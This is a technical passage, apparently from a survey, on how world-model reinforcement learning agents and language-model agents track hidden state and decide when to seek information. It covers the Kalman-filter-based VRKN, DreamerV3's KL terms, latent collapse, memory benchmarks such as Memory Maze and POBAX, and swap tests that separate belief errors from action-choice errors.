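The noise also affects when a look seems worthwhile. Suppose a model wrongly gives the prize a 5% chance of switching doors at every step. A perfect look ten steps before the agent reaches the doors then leaves it only 67% sure, so the look seems worth 3.5 instead of 10. If the doors are 22 or more steps away, the agent skips the look because it seems worth less than its penalty of 1. But if the agent did look ten steps ago and can look again at the doors, it values the second look at 6.5, although that look is worth nothing. An agent with this error neglects early information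 and later incurs the penalty repeatedly for information it already has. A belief that is too narrow, by contrast, only lowers the apparent value of looking now.

### A Kalman filter inside the world model

Becker and Neumann's remedy is the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, or VRKN. It replaces the RSSM's inference with a Kalman filter, the exact filter for linear systems with Gaussian noise, which runs in a learned latent space:

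1. An encoder turns each image into a set of readings, with a variance that states how far to trust each one.
2. Bayes' rule combines the readings with the predicted belief, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance.
3. A transition network predicts the next mean and variance.
4. During training, a backward pass revises each belief in the light of later observations. It uses a fixed formula and has no weights of its own to learn.

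The VRKN skips the backward pass when the agent acts. It has no separate deterministic memory. It represents epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the transition network so that repeated predictions differ.

The table compares Dreamer agents built on the two models. Each figure is the average of Becker and Neumann's final returns over the tasks in that row, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The top row covers eight simulated control tasks and each of the others covers four.

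| Condition | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 695 | 715 |
| Drifting discs hide parts of the image, noisy actions | 510 | 557 |
| Sliding walls hide parts of the image, noisy actions | 685 | 752 |
| One image every 4 to 8 steps | 397 | 543 |
| One image every 4 to 8 steps, noisy actions | 295 | 497 |
| Body sensors at every step, one image every 4 to 8 steps | 637 | 738 |
| The same sensors, noisy actions | 487 | 653 |

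The models perform similarly on standard tasks. The VRKN's advantage is about 10% when something covers part of the image, and it reaches 69% when images are rare and actions are noisy, which is when the agent depends most on its belief. Reconstructed images are consistent with the excess-noise explanation. In one sequence from a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, neither object was visible at first. The VRKN's reconstruction of the hidden scene barely changed over time, while the RSSM's showed movements that no observation supported.

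These results do not isolate the effect of the transition noise, because the VRKN changes the inference, the memory and the treatment of epistemic uncertainty at once. They also do not test information-seeking, because the images arrive on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does, and the actor still receives a sample from the belief without the variance. Smoothing can also leak the hidden state to the imagined actor if the latent already reflects a later observation. *KalMamba* (2024) repeats the criticism of the RSSM's uncertainty estimates and makes training with the VRKN's objective faster by running the filter and the backward pass in parallel over time.

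The excess noise helped in ordinary control. When Becker and Neumann gave the RSSM's encoder a network that reads future observations, its average score on the eight standard tasks fell from 695 to 578, and adding dropout raised it only to 603. The VRKN without dropout scored 524. Their explanation is that a model that overestimates randomness is less likely to make confident but wrong predictions in situations it has not seen, so the error compensates for the lack of an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Correcting the noise removes this protection, so the model then needs another way to avoid overconfidence.

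That explanation is plausible, but part of the modified RSSM's drop in performance could also come from training on summaries of the whole future and then acting on summaries of a single image. The VRKN result is stronger evidence because the VRKN's fixed formulas tie the belief used in training to the one used in acting, and the model still needed dropout to match the RSSM.

### KL balancing and free bits

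The loss also contains terms that engineers added to keep training stable, and these affect what the model learns from a look. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the two KL terms of DreamerV3 as follows:

Dynamics loss, weight 1: max( 1, KL( sg(q) ‖ p ) )

Representation loss, weight 0.1: max( 1, KL( q ‖ sg(p) ) )

Here q is the posterior, which is informed by the evidence, and p is the prior, which is the prediction. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its contents as fixed, so each loss moves only one of the two distributions. Holeček and Lisý call this KL balancing. Because the losses have unequal weights, training pulls the prior toward the posterior much more strongly than the reverse.

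The prior that minimises the dynamics loss is the ordinary mixture of the posteriors that could follow, so if a look shows the prize on the left half the time, the prior correctly learns 50%. But the latent is a set of categorical variables that the prior predicts separately, which can produce errors. If two variables both encode the prize's side, the prior can give each the correct 50% and still draw contradictory values in half of its imagined looks. The representation loss discourages this duplication, since encoding the side twice adds 1.39 nats to the loss instead of 0.69.

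The training objective also discourages the model from encoding faint clues. Once the divergence is above 1 nat, encoding a one-bit clue adds 0.069 to the loss, a tenth of the clue's 0.69 nats. Unless the clue also helps predict rewards, it has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset this. If the decoder's loss is half the squared error and pixel values run from 0 to 1, encoding a clue that changes one value by 0.1 lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.00125. The clue would have to change 56 values by that much, or about 19 pixels in three colours, to be worth encoding. Below 1 nat, free bits remove the penalty, so encoding even a faint clue adds nothing to the loss.

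### A clue below the threshold

The same threshold can stop the model from learning what a clue means, even when the encoder has already taken the clue in. This is a derivation from the published loss. Suppose the agent looks, sees the prize on the left, and opens a door a few steps later. The next image shows either the prize or an empty room. To learn that the look predicts this image, the model has to keep the result of the look in its memory h, and some part of the loss has to reward this.

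The reconstruction loss doesn't train the model to connect the look with the outcome, because the encoder receives the new image and can pass the outcome on through z. The reward loss doesn't either, because the reward head trains on posterior states and can get the reward from the new image. Only the dynamics loss could teach the connection. A model that has not learned it gives each outcome a probability of 50%, which adds 0.69 nats. If the model predicts everything else in the image well, the total stays below 1 nat, where the loss is flat and so doesn't train the model to make the connection.

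Let u be the divergence from everything else in that step, and r the probability that the prior gives to the outcome the look implied. Learning stops once u − ln r falls to 1. The model therefore learns to treat a perfect look as if it were right with probability r:

| Divergence from everything else, u (nats) | Learned reliability of a perfect look, r | Apparent value of the look |
|---|---|---|
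| 0.3 or less | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 1 or more | 1.00 | 10 |

Up to about 0.4 nats, the look seems to be worth no more than its penalty of 1, so the imagined actor learns to skip it. The model represents the look most accurately when the rest of the scene is hard to predict, so a test environment with only two doors would be the most likely to show the failure. Becker and Neumann trained with a threshold of 3 nats, following the first versions of PlaNet and Dreamer, which is enough to hide four such clues in the same step.

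Several things could prevent this. If the image does not show the outcome, the reward head can predict it only from memory, so the reward loss trains the model to keep the clue. If u varies between episodes, the episodes where it is above the threshold still push r upwards. A clue that predicts many later images has more chances to be learned than one that matters only once. One can test for the problem by retraining the agent with a much lower threshold and checking whether it starts to look.

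### Collapse in recent world models

Many newer world models have no decoder and predict the next latent instead of the next image. Such a model can make its predictions perfect by giving every image the same latent. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes the main defences against this collapse. Reconstruction, as in Dreamer, prevents it but uses capacity on visual details that are often irrelevant to control. The TD-MPC agents predict the output of a slowly changing copy of their own encoder, so a constant prediction never stays correct for long.

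*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that makes the latents as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution, so the encoder cannot give every observation the same latent. According to *AnyGoal* (2026), the Sensorimotor World Model keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor but replaces this term with inverse dynamics, the task of inferring which action led from one latent to the next.

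Neither defence against collapse guarantees that the latents keep the information the agent looked for. Latents can follow a Gaussian distribution while varying only with the wallpaper. Inverse dynamics requires the latents to encode that the agent looked, but not which side the prize was on. A model can therefore pass a test for total collapse even if its latents omit the prize's location.

Such terms have a measurable but moderate benefit. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports that a navigation model collided in 13.45% of episodes with its anti-collapse term, 16.40% without it, and 18.05% with no imagined future at all. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared DreamerV3 with two variants that have no decoder, after a period of exploration without task rewards. DreamerV3 generally did better in simulated control and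 in Craftax, a survival game played from images. The variants differ in other ways too, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

A model can also collapse because it predicts well without the latent. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a large pretrained video model to regenerate a clip from its opening frame and a latent describing the motion. After 2,000 training steps, the model ignored the latent. It generated video of a robot arm moving towards a cup whether the latent came from a clip in which the arm picked up a tissue or from one in which nothing moved. The model could already generate a plausible future from the opening frame, so it gained little from using the latent.

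Li and colleagues prevented this by training on pairs of clips that share the opening frame and differ only in the motion, so only the latent could account for the difference. At 2,000 steps the latent for stillness already produced a still scene, and at 13,000 both latents produced the right motion. They show this on a single example, and their latent describes a motion rather than a hidden state. In the two-door example, the equivalent would be pairs of episodes identical except for the prize's position.

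*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a failure that bears more directly on whether an agent looks, which it calls counterfactual collapse. Two courses of action lead to different outcomes, but the model's imagined latents for them are nearly the same because the images look alike. If this happens with "look, then open" and "wait, then open", looking appears to have no value. The paper scores how well the distance between imagined latents separates futures with different outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a task where a robot pushes partly hidden objects, an RSSM trained mainly on reconstruction scored 0.61 and a Dreamer-style model scored 0.69. The paper's own model, which learns to keep the latents for such futures apart, scored 0.84.

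Success in the same task rose in the same order, from 47.8% to 62.9% to 74.6%. In a maze of identical-looking corridors, the three models succeeded in 52.4%, 65.7% and 78.9% of episodes. When Zhou and Zhang trained their model without pairs of futures that look alike but end differently, success fell to 67.5% in the pushing task and 69.1% in the maze. But their model learned from outcome labels based on the simulator's true state, and they gave no competing model the same labels. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from how the model uses it.

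An ensemble can also collapse, which removes the disagreement that many agents use to measure uncertainty. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tested an agent that has to evade predators whose strategies switch at random. Keeping several latent samples at once, instead of one, consistently improved the agent's performance. An ensemble of priors meant to provide epistemic uncertainty failed because its members converged on nearly identical predictions.

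## Forgetting and mistracking in memory benchmarks

A world model can encode an observation and still forget it before the agent has to choose. The observation then can't improve the choice, and an agent that expects this has no reason to look. Memory benchmarks are therefore relevant to information-seeking, although researchers designed most of them to measure only memory.

### How forgetting changes the value of a look

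Take the two doors again, with a clue that makes the likelier door the right one with probability p. The agent can take a perfect look some time before it chooses, and it still holds the result at the doors with probability r. If it has forgotten, it falls back on the clue. The look is then worth r times its usual value, so it pays only if

20r(1 − p) > 1

The agent should look only if r is above 0.1 when p = 0.5, above 0.25 when p = 0.8, and above 0.5 when p = 0.9.

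If the agent can look again whenever it notices that it has forgotten, it needs 1/r looks on average before it retains one, so it earns 10 − 1/r. This beats opening a door at once under the same condition. As its memory gets worse, the agent therefore looks more often until the condition fails, and then it doesn't look at all. The table shows this for p = 0.8.

| Chance of retaining a look, r | Average number of looks | Average return |
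|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6.0 |

Overconfident agents also skip looks, and underconfident ones also repeat them, so counting looks does not identify the cause. Changing the delay between the look and the choice helps distinguish forgetting from overconfidence. If the look comes right before the doors, an agent that stopped looking because it forgets should start again, perhaps after some retraining, while an overconfident agent will keep skipping it.

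If the agent looks repeatedly, the tester can block the second look and force a choice. An underconfident agent then opens the right door nearly every time, because it still has the information. A forgetful agent that would have looked again chooses correctly only as often as the clue allows, which is 80% of the time here. It should also look again more often as the delay grows.

Mistracking affects behavior differently from forgetting. Suppose the agent always remembers some answer, but the answer is right only with probability q. Looking then improves the return by 20(q − p), before subtracting the penalty of 1 for looking, so at p = 0.8 it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.85. If q is 0.75 and the agent trusts its memory completely, it looks and expects to earn 9, but earns 4 on average, 2 less than if it had just followed the clue. It doesn't look again, because it has no evidence that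 its memory is wrong.

Dreamer never computes r or q. Its actor learns the value of looking from imagined rollouts, so that value depends on how long facts stay in memory during those rollouts. If facts fade faster there than during real interaction, the actor looks too little even when its real memory is good enough. This follows from how the algorithm works and is not a measured result.

The most direct experiment on the mechanism used agents without a world model. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a transformer only to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring. One task was a choice among three slot machines with unknown odds, and the other was a small grid with holes and a goal. Each task stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, so what the agent learned early could help it later. They then shortened the history that the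 transformer could read. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an agent that knows the task.

| History the agent can read (tokens) | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | not reported |

The grid's scores collapse sooner because its episodes are longer. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without memory, and the retention calculation predicts the same. But they infer exploration mainly from reward, and an agent that searched and then forgot would also score about zero.

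An agent can also explore without valuing information. On the slot machines, the agent kept exploring even when Rentschler and Roberts trained it to maximize reward only in the current episode, which ended before it could use what it discovered. They attribute this to something like Thompson sampling, where an agent acts on one random guess about which option is best. Its choices therefore vary while it is uncertain, whether or not it benefits from what it learns.

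### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, a benchmark used to test several later world models. Each episode takes place in a new random maze with three to six coloured objects. The agent sees a first-person image whose border shows the colour of the object it must find. Touching that object earns a reward of 1 and changes the border to a new colour. Walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in the smallest mazes (9×9) and 4,000 in the largest (15×15).

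An agent that remembers the maze walks straight to objects it has seen before, so it finds more of them than an agent that has to search again every time. The human baseline comes from one player, who played ten recorded episodes in each maze size and scored about three quarters as much as an agent that sees the map. The player's rewards came slowly at first and faster later, as expected in a test of memory. The slow phase lasted longer in larger mazes, which suggests that the player had to see objects several times before remembering where they were.

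The standard version of Dreamer started every 48-step training sequence with a blank memory. Pasukonis and colleagues carried the memory over from each sequence to the next, which raised the score on 13×13 mazes from 11.6 to 21.4. They then added a loss that trained the RSSM to predict where the objects were, with true positions from the simulator as targets.

| | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
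| Dreamer, memory carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, with the position loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Agent that sees the map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |

The extra loss changed what the model kept in memory but not how the policy was trained. The 74% improvement on 13×13 is therefore good evidence that memory was the bottleneck there. On 15×15 the score more than doubled but stayed far below the human's, so either the loss did not repair the memory or something else was also wrong.

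The better memory lets the agent use what it has seen and, by the retention calculation, also makes looking around more worthwhile. The return doesn't show how the memory helped, because an agent that searched exactly as before could have scored the same as one that began to inspect side rooms.

Probes on recorded episodes also indicate that the RSSM retained little of the wall layout in large mazes. In 9×9 mazes, a probe on its state recovered 94.0% of the layout, compared with 84.1% for a model without memory. In 15×15 mazes, the figures were 80.5% and 78.7%, and a constant guess scored 78.3%. The RSSM retained more about the objects than about the walls.

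IMPALA, an agent without a world model, scored 17.7 on the largest mazes, about three times Dreamer's score. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that a policy trained directly on rewards keeps only what the task requires, while a world model is trained to retain everything in its observations. If they are right, learning to predict irrelevant details such as wallpaper can make a world model forget the information the agent looked for.

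### Longer memories and learning within an episode

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced Dreamer's recurrent network with structured state-space layers. These layers carry information forward by a linear rule that preserves it over many steps, and they can be trained on all the steps of a sequence in parallel. The resulting agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), scored 52.0 on 11×11 mazes and 58.1 on 13×13, both above the human score. That score comes from a single player, and the lead of 2.6 on 13×13 is smaller than the standard error of 3.5, so it may be due to chance. On 15×15 mazes, R2I scored 40.9, or 60% of the human score.

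Long training sequences mattered as much as the new layers. In a simpler task, where the correct final action depends on the opening observation, models trained on 64-step sequences failed completely on episodes longer than 64 steps, while models trained on 256-step sequences still succeeded. R2I's listed sequence length is 1,024 steps, which covers a whole 9×9 episode but only a quarter of a 15×15 one. This may explain part of the shortfall on 15×15, although 13×13 episodes are also far longer than 1,024 steps.

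In November 2026, Burchi and colleagues instead stored each maze in the network's weights. At the start of a test episode, their agent copies its trained networks, then keeps training the copies as it walks. Half of each batch comes from the current episode and half from old training data. The old data keeps the networks from overfitting to the few images seen so far. The image encoder and decoder stay fixed because they process single images and contain nothing specific to one maze.

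| Agent | Training steps | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, memory carried over | 100 million | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| With test-time training | 100 million | 32.5 | 7.9 |
| R2I | 400 million | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| With test-time training | 400 million | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human player | | 55.5 | 67.7 |

R2I's score on the largest mazes rose from 42.0 to 54.1, which closes almost half of the gap to the human. The gain grew as the agent saw more of the maze, which suggests that it comes from better memory. After 4,000 steps, the agent was collecting 53.7% more reward per step than without the method. In a simplified two-dimensional version of the maze, further training on old episodes alone barely changed R2I's score, from 171.6 to 171.7, while adding the current episode raised it to 244.3, so extra computation does not explain the gain there. The method is slow, taking about 40 minutes per episode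 in the largest three-dimensional mazes.

Dreamer's results suggest that storing observations is not enough to prevent mistracking. Test-time training raised its score from 46.2 to 185.0 in the two-dimensional 15×15 maze, where a place always looks the same, but only from 6.0 to 7.9 in three dimensions, where a place looks different from every angle. An agent with a perfect record of its images can still mistrack if it does not recognise that it has returned to the same corner.

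The method also retrains the actor during the episode, so the agent may have searched differently as well as remembered more. Burchi and colleagues do not separate the two effects. They use the method only in test episodes, but they expect that using it during training, which they leave for future work, would help the agent collect more informative data.

Some studies remove search by fixing the agent's route. *On Memory* (2025) compares memory mechanisms on episodes from two-room mazes in which a script controls the agent. The models receive a stretch of the episode and then must predict it again in imagination, over horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Because every model receives the same images, differences in the scores come from memory and prediction, but the test includes no decisions about where to look.

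Better prediction doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Samsami and colleagues compared two versions of DreamerV3 in Memory Maze. The version whose encoder did not read the memory h reconstructed images less accurately but earned more reward.

Memory Maze doesn't test whether an agent can replace facts that are no longer true. Its objects never move, so old facts about their positions stay true. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tasks in which such facts can become false, and finds that networks with a learned mechanism for forgetting handle them better than networks with cached or rigidly structured memories. A driver who walks to yesterday's parking space remembers correctly where the car was but is wrong about where it is now, and a benchmark that rewards only retention would miss this kind of mistracking.

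### A remembered fact that earns nothing in imagination

Even a fact that survives in memory may not affect what the actor learns. In R2I, for example, state-space layers carry information forward in a hidden state x, but the heads that predict reward and reconstruct images read a separate output, h, so a fact can be present in x and absent from h. Samsami and colleagues found that the policy did better in memory tasks when it could read x, and in Memory Maze the version that read only h got worse as training went on. Even when the policy reads x, the reward head still reads only h. If an object's location is missing from h, the reward head predicts no reward for walking to the object in imagination.

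Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this connection directly in *Perception into Imagination*. Their method, executable perceptual memory (EPM), gives DreamerV3 an explicit record of the direction and distance of each object the agent has seen, and how long ago the agent saw it. A detector and a motion estimator fill in this record from camera images. During imagination, the record changes with the agent's predicted movements, so if the agent imagines turning right, an object that was straight ahead is now recorded on the agent's left.

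All the compared agents received the record in their real observations. They differed in which networks could also read the record directly during imagination, and in whether the record then moved with the agent or stayed frozen. Most also had extra training for the reward head, to predict real rewards along recorded actions without any new images. The table gives the returns after 1 million steps.

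| Actor and critic read | Reward head reads | Extra reward training | 9×9 | 13×13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | No record | Yes | 17.3 | 14.2 |
| Frozen record | No record | Yes | 17.2 | not run |
| Frozen record | Frozen record | Yes | 12.1 | not run |
| Moving record | No record | No | 19.1 | 23.4 |
| Moving record | No record | Yes | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Moving record (EPM) | Moving record (EPM) | Yes | 25.2 | 30.4 |

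The last two rows differ only in whether the reward head can read the record, and reading it adds 11.4 points on 13×13. In a maze with different graphics and movement, the gain was only 1.0 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Letting the reward head read a frozen record was worse than giving it none, probably because an object recorded as ten steps away stays ten steps away however far the imagined agent walks, so the head cannot detect when the agent arrives.

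Li and colleagues also measured whether imagined rewards appeared at the right time. They replayed real action sequences in imagination and added up the predicted reward around the moment when the agent actually reached its target. They then subtracted the reward predicted over a similar stretch without an arrival. A reward head that predicted every reward perfectly would score 1, but the score can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

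For targets that the agent remembered but could not see, the score on 9×9 rose from 0.154 to 0.587 when the reward head could read the moving record. For visible targets, it rose from 0.482 to 0.679. So without that access, the actor could read where a remembered object was but got little imagined reward for going there. This has the same effect on learning as a low r, because the actor is trained as if the fact were going to be lost.

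This failure probably occurs because the reward head normally trains on states that already include the image of the arrival, while imagined states lack it. Memory Maze adds a complication, because touching an object immediately changes the border to the next colour. If training pairs the reward with the record after this change, the head learns to associate the reward for the last target with the location of the next one. Li and colleagues therefore pair each reward with the record from before the change.

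Another test of the same idea used Concentration, the card game in which players turn over cards to find pairs. The policy trained entirely on imagined games, which either kept the cards the agent had already seen or dealt all the cards afresh. With the seen cards kept, three training runs scored 0.475, 0.367 and 0.490 in the real game. With all the cards dealt afresh, the scores were 0.147, 0.181 and 0.027, because the imagined games contradicted the agent's memories and the policy didn't learn to use them.

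These results concern what happens to a good record after the agent has it. Li and colleagues trained the detector and motion estimator on simulator labels before the agent began to learn, so the results do not show that a world model would build such a record by itself. Their scores after 1 million steps are also not comparable with R2I's after 400 million.

### Checking that memory matters

An agent can score low on a task with hidden information for reasons other than poor memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They call a task memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when the learning method and network size are roughly the same. If there is no such gap, better memory won't raise the score.

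Some popular tasks fail the test. In simulated control tasks that hide the speeds of a robot's joints, a recurrent agent that saw only positions beat a memoryless agent that saw the full state for two of the robots. The recurrent network must therefore have helped in some way other than by recovering hidden information. Tao and colleagues also found that the network's width and the number of parallel environments could change the scores considerably.

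The POBAX benchmark includes only tasks where an agent with more state information scores higher than one that sees only the current observation. Three learning methods with memory, run on these tasks with 30 random seeds, all scored between those two agents, so memory measurably helped and could help more. None of the three methods used a world model.

One of the tasks, the game Battleship, suggests how to measure search separately. Tao and colleagues describe three versions of what the player can see:

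- only whether the last shot hit;
- a grid of all past hits and misses;
- the grid and the positions of the ships.

The difference in return between the top two versions measures how much return a player loses by having to remember, and the difference between the bottom two measures how much it loses by not knowing where the ships are. A player with the full grid no longer has to remember anything, but still has to decide which square would be most informative.

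The same comparison works at the two doors. With a clue of 0.8 and an r of 0.2, the agent opens a door without looking and earns 6. If the tester gives it a written record of what it sees, looking becomes worthwhile and a well-trained agent earns 9. An overconfident agent with the same record still doesn't look and earns 6.

POBAX also includes RockSample, in which the agent checks rocks with a sensor that is less reliable at a distance, then collects the good ones. The agent must both gather information and remember it. The score is still the return, so a low score could come from checking too few rocks or from forgetting which were good.

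### Measuring the search itself

Most of these benchmarks measure whether an agent remembers well enough to earn reward, but not whether it looked for information when it should have. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that memory benchmarks also usually hold the training signal fixed, so they do not show whether a bonus for exploring would change the differences between memory designs.

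*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that accept images. The agent sees a picture of one or two handwritten digits through a small window, which it can move a limited number of times before naming the digits. Besides the outcome, the researchers record how much of each digit the agent has seen, how often it returns to the same place, and when it stops. Because the agents are language models, the results carry over to world models only by analogy.

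In a task with two digits, Gemini 3.7 Flash had only its written notes in place of its earlier views, and 45.1% of its moves returned to places it had already seen. When it also had to write down coordinates, this fell to 13.6% and its accuracy rose from 6% to 28%. But it still missed one of the digits completely in 23 of 100 episodes, compared with 24 before. Writing down coordinates reduced repetition but barely changed the neglect of unseen areas, so a tester should measure the two separately.

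Toh and colleagues also tested the effect of memory alone by holding the search fixed. They assembled the views an agent had collected into one picture and asked the same model to name the digits again. For Gemini 3.7 Flash with written notes, accuracy on two digits rose from 6% to 51%. The agent had often collected enough evidence but failed to combine it in memory. A similar test for a world model would replay the agent's observations into a better memory and check whether the agent could then choose correctly.

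Repeated visits can be evidence of good memory rather than forgetting. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), agents without a world model searched for food in a simulated landscape. They first explored broadly, then returned by direct routes to food patches they remembered. The study also found that agents with similar final scores could behave very differently.

Memory Maze could support better measures without any change to the task, because the simulator records the walls, the objects and the agent's position. When the agent has already seen its target, the tester can divide the length of its route by the shortest possible one. A ratio close to 1 means the agent remembered where the target was. If it wanders, it has probably forgotten, and if it walks straight to the wrong object, it has mistracked. When the agent has not yet seen its target, the tester can instead measure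 the share of its steps that reveal a new part of the maze.

Detours come closest to measuring how much the agent values information. Suppose the agent is walking to an object it remembers and passes a room it has never entered. Looking inside takes 8 steps. There is a 50% chance that the room holds an object the agent will need later, and knowing its location would save 40 steps of searching. The detour then saves 20r steps on average, so it is worth making if r is above 0.4. The agent has less time to use the information near the end of an episode, so a good agent should make its detours early.

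A tester could count these detours in ordinary episodes, then retrain the agent with a reliable record of everything it sees and count again. If the detours increase, the agent had been searching less because its memory was poor.

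## Finding out whether the belief or the choice of action is at fault

A tester can separate errors in the belief from errors in the choice of action by replacing one part of the agent and keeping the rest. Giving an agent a reliable memory and counting its detours again uses the same method. A tester who has an exact filter and the best action rule, which turns the belief into an action, can pair either the exact filter's belief or the agent's own with either the best action rule or the agent's own.

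### The swap test

In the two-door example, the evidence supports a belief of 0.80. One agent has a correct action rule, which is to look whenever the belief is below 0.95, but its overconfident filter returns 0.97. Another has an exact filter but never looks. Both open a door immediately and earn 6, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which part is faulty. The table shows what these two agents, and a third with both faults, earn after each replacement.

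| Agent | Unchanged | Exact filter | Best action rule | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident filter, correct rule | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Exact filter, never looks | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Overconfident filter, never looks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The case in the bottom row is the reason to run all the combinations, because a tester who replaced only one part at a time would see no improvement and might conclude that both parts were sound.

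It also helps to count the agent's looks as well as its reward, because a tester can see in every episode whether the agent looked. Opening a door at 0.80 returns +10 or −10, with a standard deviation of 8, so the tester needs 64 episodes to measure the average reward to within a standard error of 1.

The "best action rule" can mean the best rule for a correct belief or the best rule for a particular filter. The two differ for the filter that returns 0.97 whether the evidence supports 0.80 or 0.99. If those cases are equally common, the best rule for a correct belief always opens a door with this filter and earns 7.9 on average, while a rule retrained for the filter always looks and earns 9. An exact filter with the best rule for a correct belief earns 9.4, so only a better filter can recover the remaining 0.4.

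An action rule that has adapted to a faulty filter can perform worse when that filter is replaced with an exact one. Suppose the faulty filter returns 0.97 when the evidence supports 0.80, and 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.97. The agent learns to look again when the filter returns 0.97 and to open when it returns 0.99. With an exact filter, the agent looks needlessly when the belief is 0.97, and earns 9 instead of 9.4. A tester who sees the return fall after installing an exact filter should therefore retrain the action rule before concluding whether the belief or the choice of action is at fault.

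### Giving a language model an exact belief

The filter is easy to replace in a language-model agent because the agent can read a belief as text. *Belief-State Engine* tests this in the tiger problem, where opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. GPT-4o, an older language model, chose the actions in every version of the agent, and each version played the same 40 episodes.

| What the model receives | Average number of listens | Right door | Average discounted return |
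|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 0 | 80% | −12.00 |
| Its own written belief | 0 | 80% | −12.00 |
| Exact probabilities | 1.45 | 95% | 3.06 |

With the exact probabilities, the model listened before it opened a door, which suggests that the missing part was the belief. The evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals for the returns overlap and only 84% of a further 25 episodes with the same exact filter succeeded. A filter deliberately broken so that observations could not change the belief had a clearer effect. The belief stayed at 0.50, and the agent listened about 19 times per 20-step episode.

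The model's choice to listen does not show that it accounts for the value of information, because it was instructed to maximise the expected immediate reward. At a belief of 0.85, opening a door averages −6.5 and listening gives −1, so listening is better even if it reveals nothing. At the two doors with a belief of 0.80, opening averages 6 and looking gives −1, so an agent following the same instructions would never look there, even with an exact filter.

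The exact filter did not clearly increase the agent's return in a larger task, where the agent scans a six-node computer network for weaknesses and exploits them. Either the action rule limited the return, or 40 episodes were too few to show a difference.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) also keeps the language model fixed and varies only the information it can request. An agent that could ask about the current state and simulate its next action was more efficient and performed better than the base agent. *ABBEL* (2025) allows a finer test because it calls the model once to update a written belief and again to choose an action from that belief alone. A tester could edit the belief between the two calls and see whether the action changes. In a variant that also shows the model the full history, the edit might have no effect, because the model could still read the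 original evidence.

### Information self-locking

Replacing parts of a finished agent doesn't explain why training left them faulty. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent trained only on final outcomes can end up asking uninformative questions and making poor use of the answers, even while its reward rises. In this state, which they call information self-locking, each fault can prevent training from correcting the other.

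In the researchers' main tasks, a language model alternates between asking a question and writing a numerical estimate of the hidden answer. It is rewarded only at the end. Most experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. For two of the tasks, the researchers defined separate measures of how well the model chooses questions and how well it updates its belief.

| Task | Hidden state | Measure of action selection | Measure of belief tracking |
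|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | How much a user cares about each attribute of a film | Whether the agent compares films that involve a trade-off | Increase in similarity between the estimate and the user's true preferences |
| MediQ | The right answer to a medical question, out of four | Number of new clinical facts in the patient's reply | Increase in support for the right answer, relative to the strongest wrong one |

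Comparing two films is uninformative when there is no trade-off, meaning one film is at least as good as the other on every attribute in question. During training, reward rose in both tasks, but belief tracking improved only slightly and action selection stayed flat or got worse. The measures of belief tracking and action selection are not fully independent, because an agent that asks a useless question can't learn from the answer. A correct update can also move the belief away from the truth when the evidence is misleading.

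Zou and colleagues separated belief updating from the choice of questions by replaying identical sequences of questions and changing only how the agent processed the answers. They compared the agent's own updates with hand-written rules and with updates by frontier language models. The informativeness of the questions correlated much more closely with the reward when the updates were stronger, so the agent's poor updates had been hiding the benefit of good questions.

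A replay tests less than a live swap because its questions are fixed, so a better belief can improve the final answer but not the questions. In the two-door example, the overconfident agent doesn't look, so in a replay the exact filter still gives the same door the higher probability and the return stays at 6. In a live swap, the exact filter leads the agent to look, and the return rises to 9.

### Answering every question with "Unknown"

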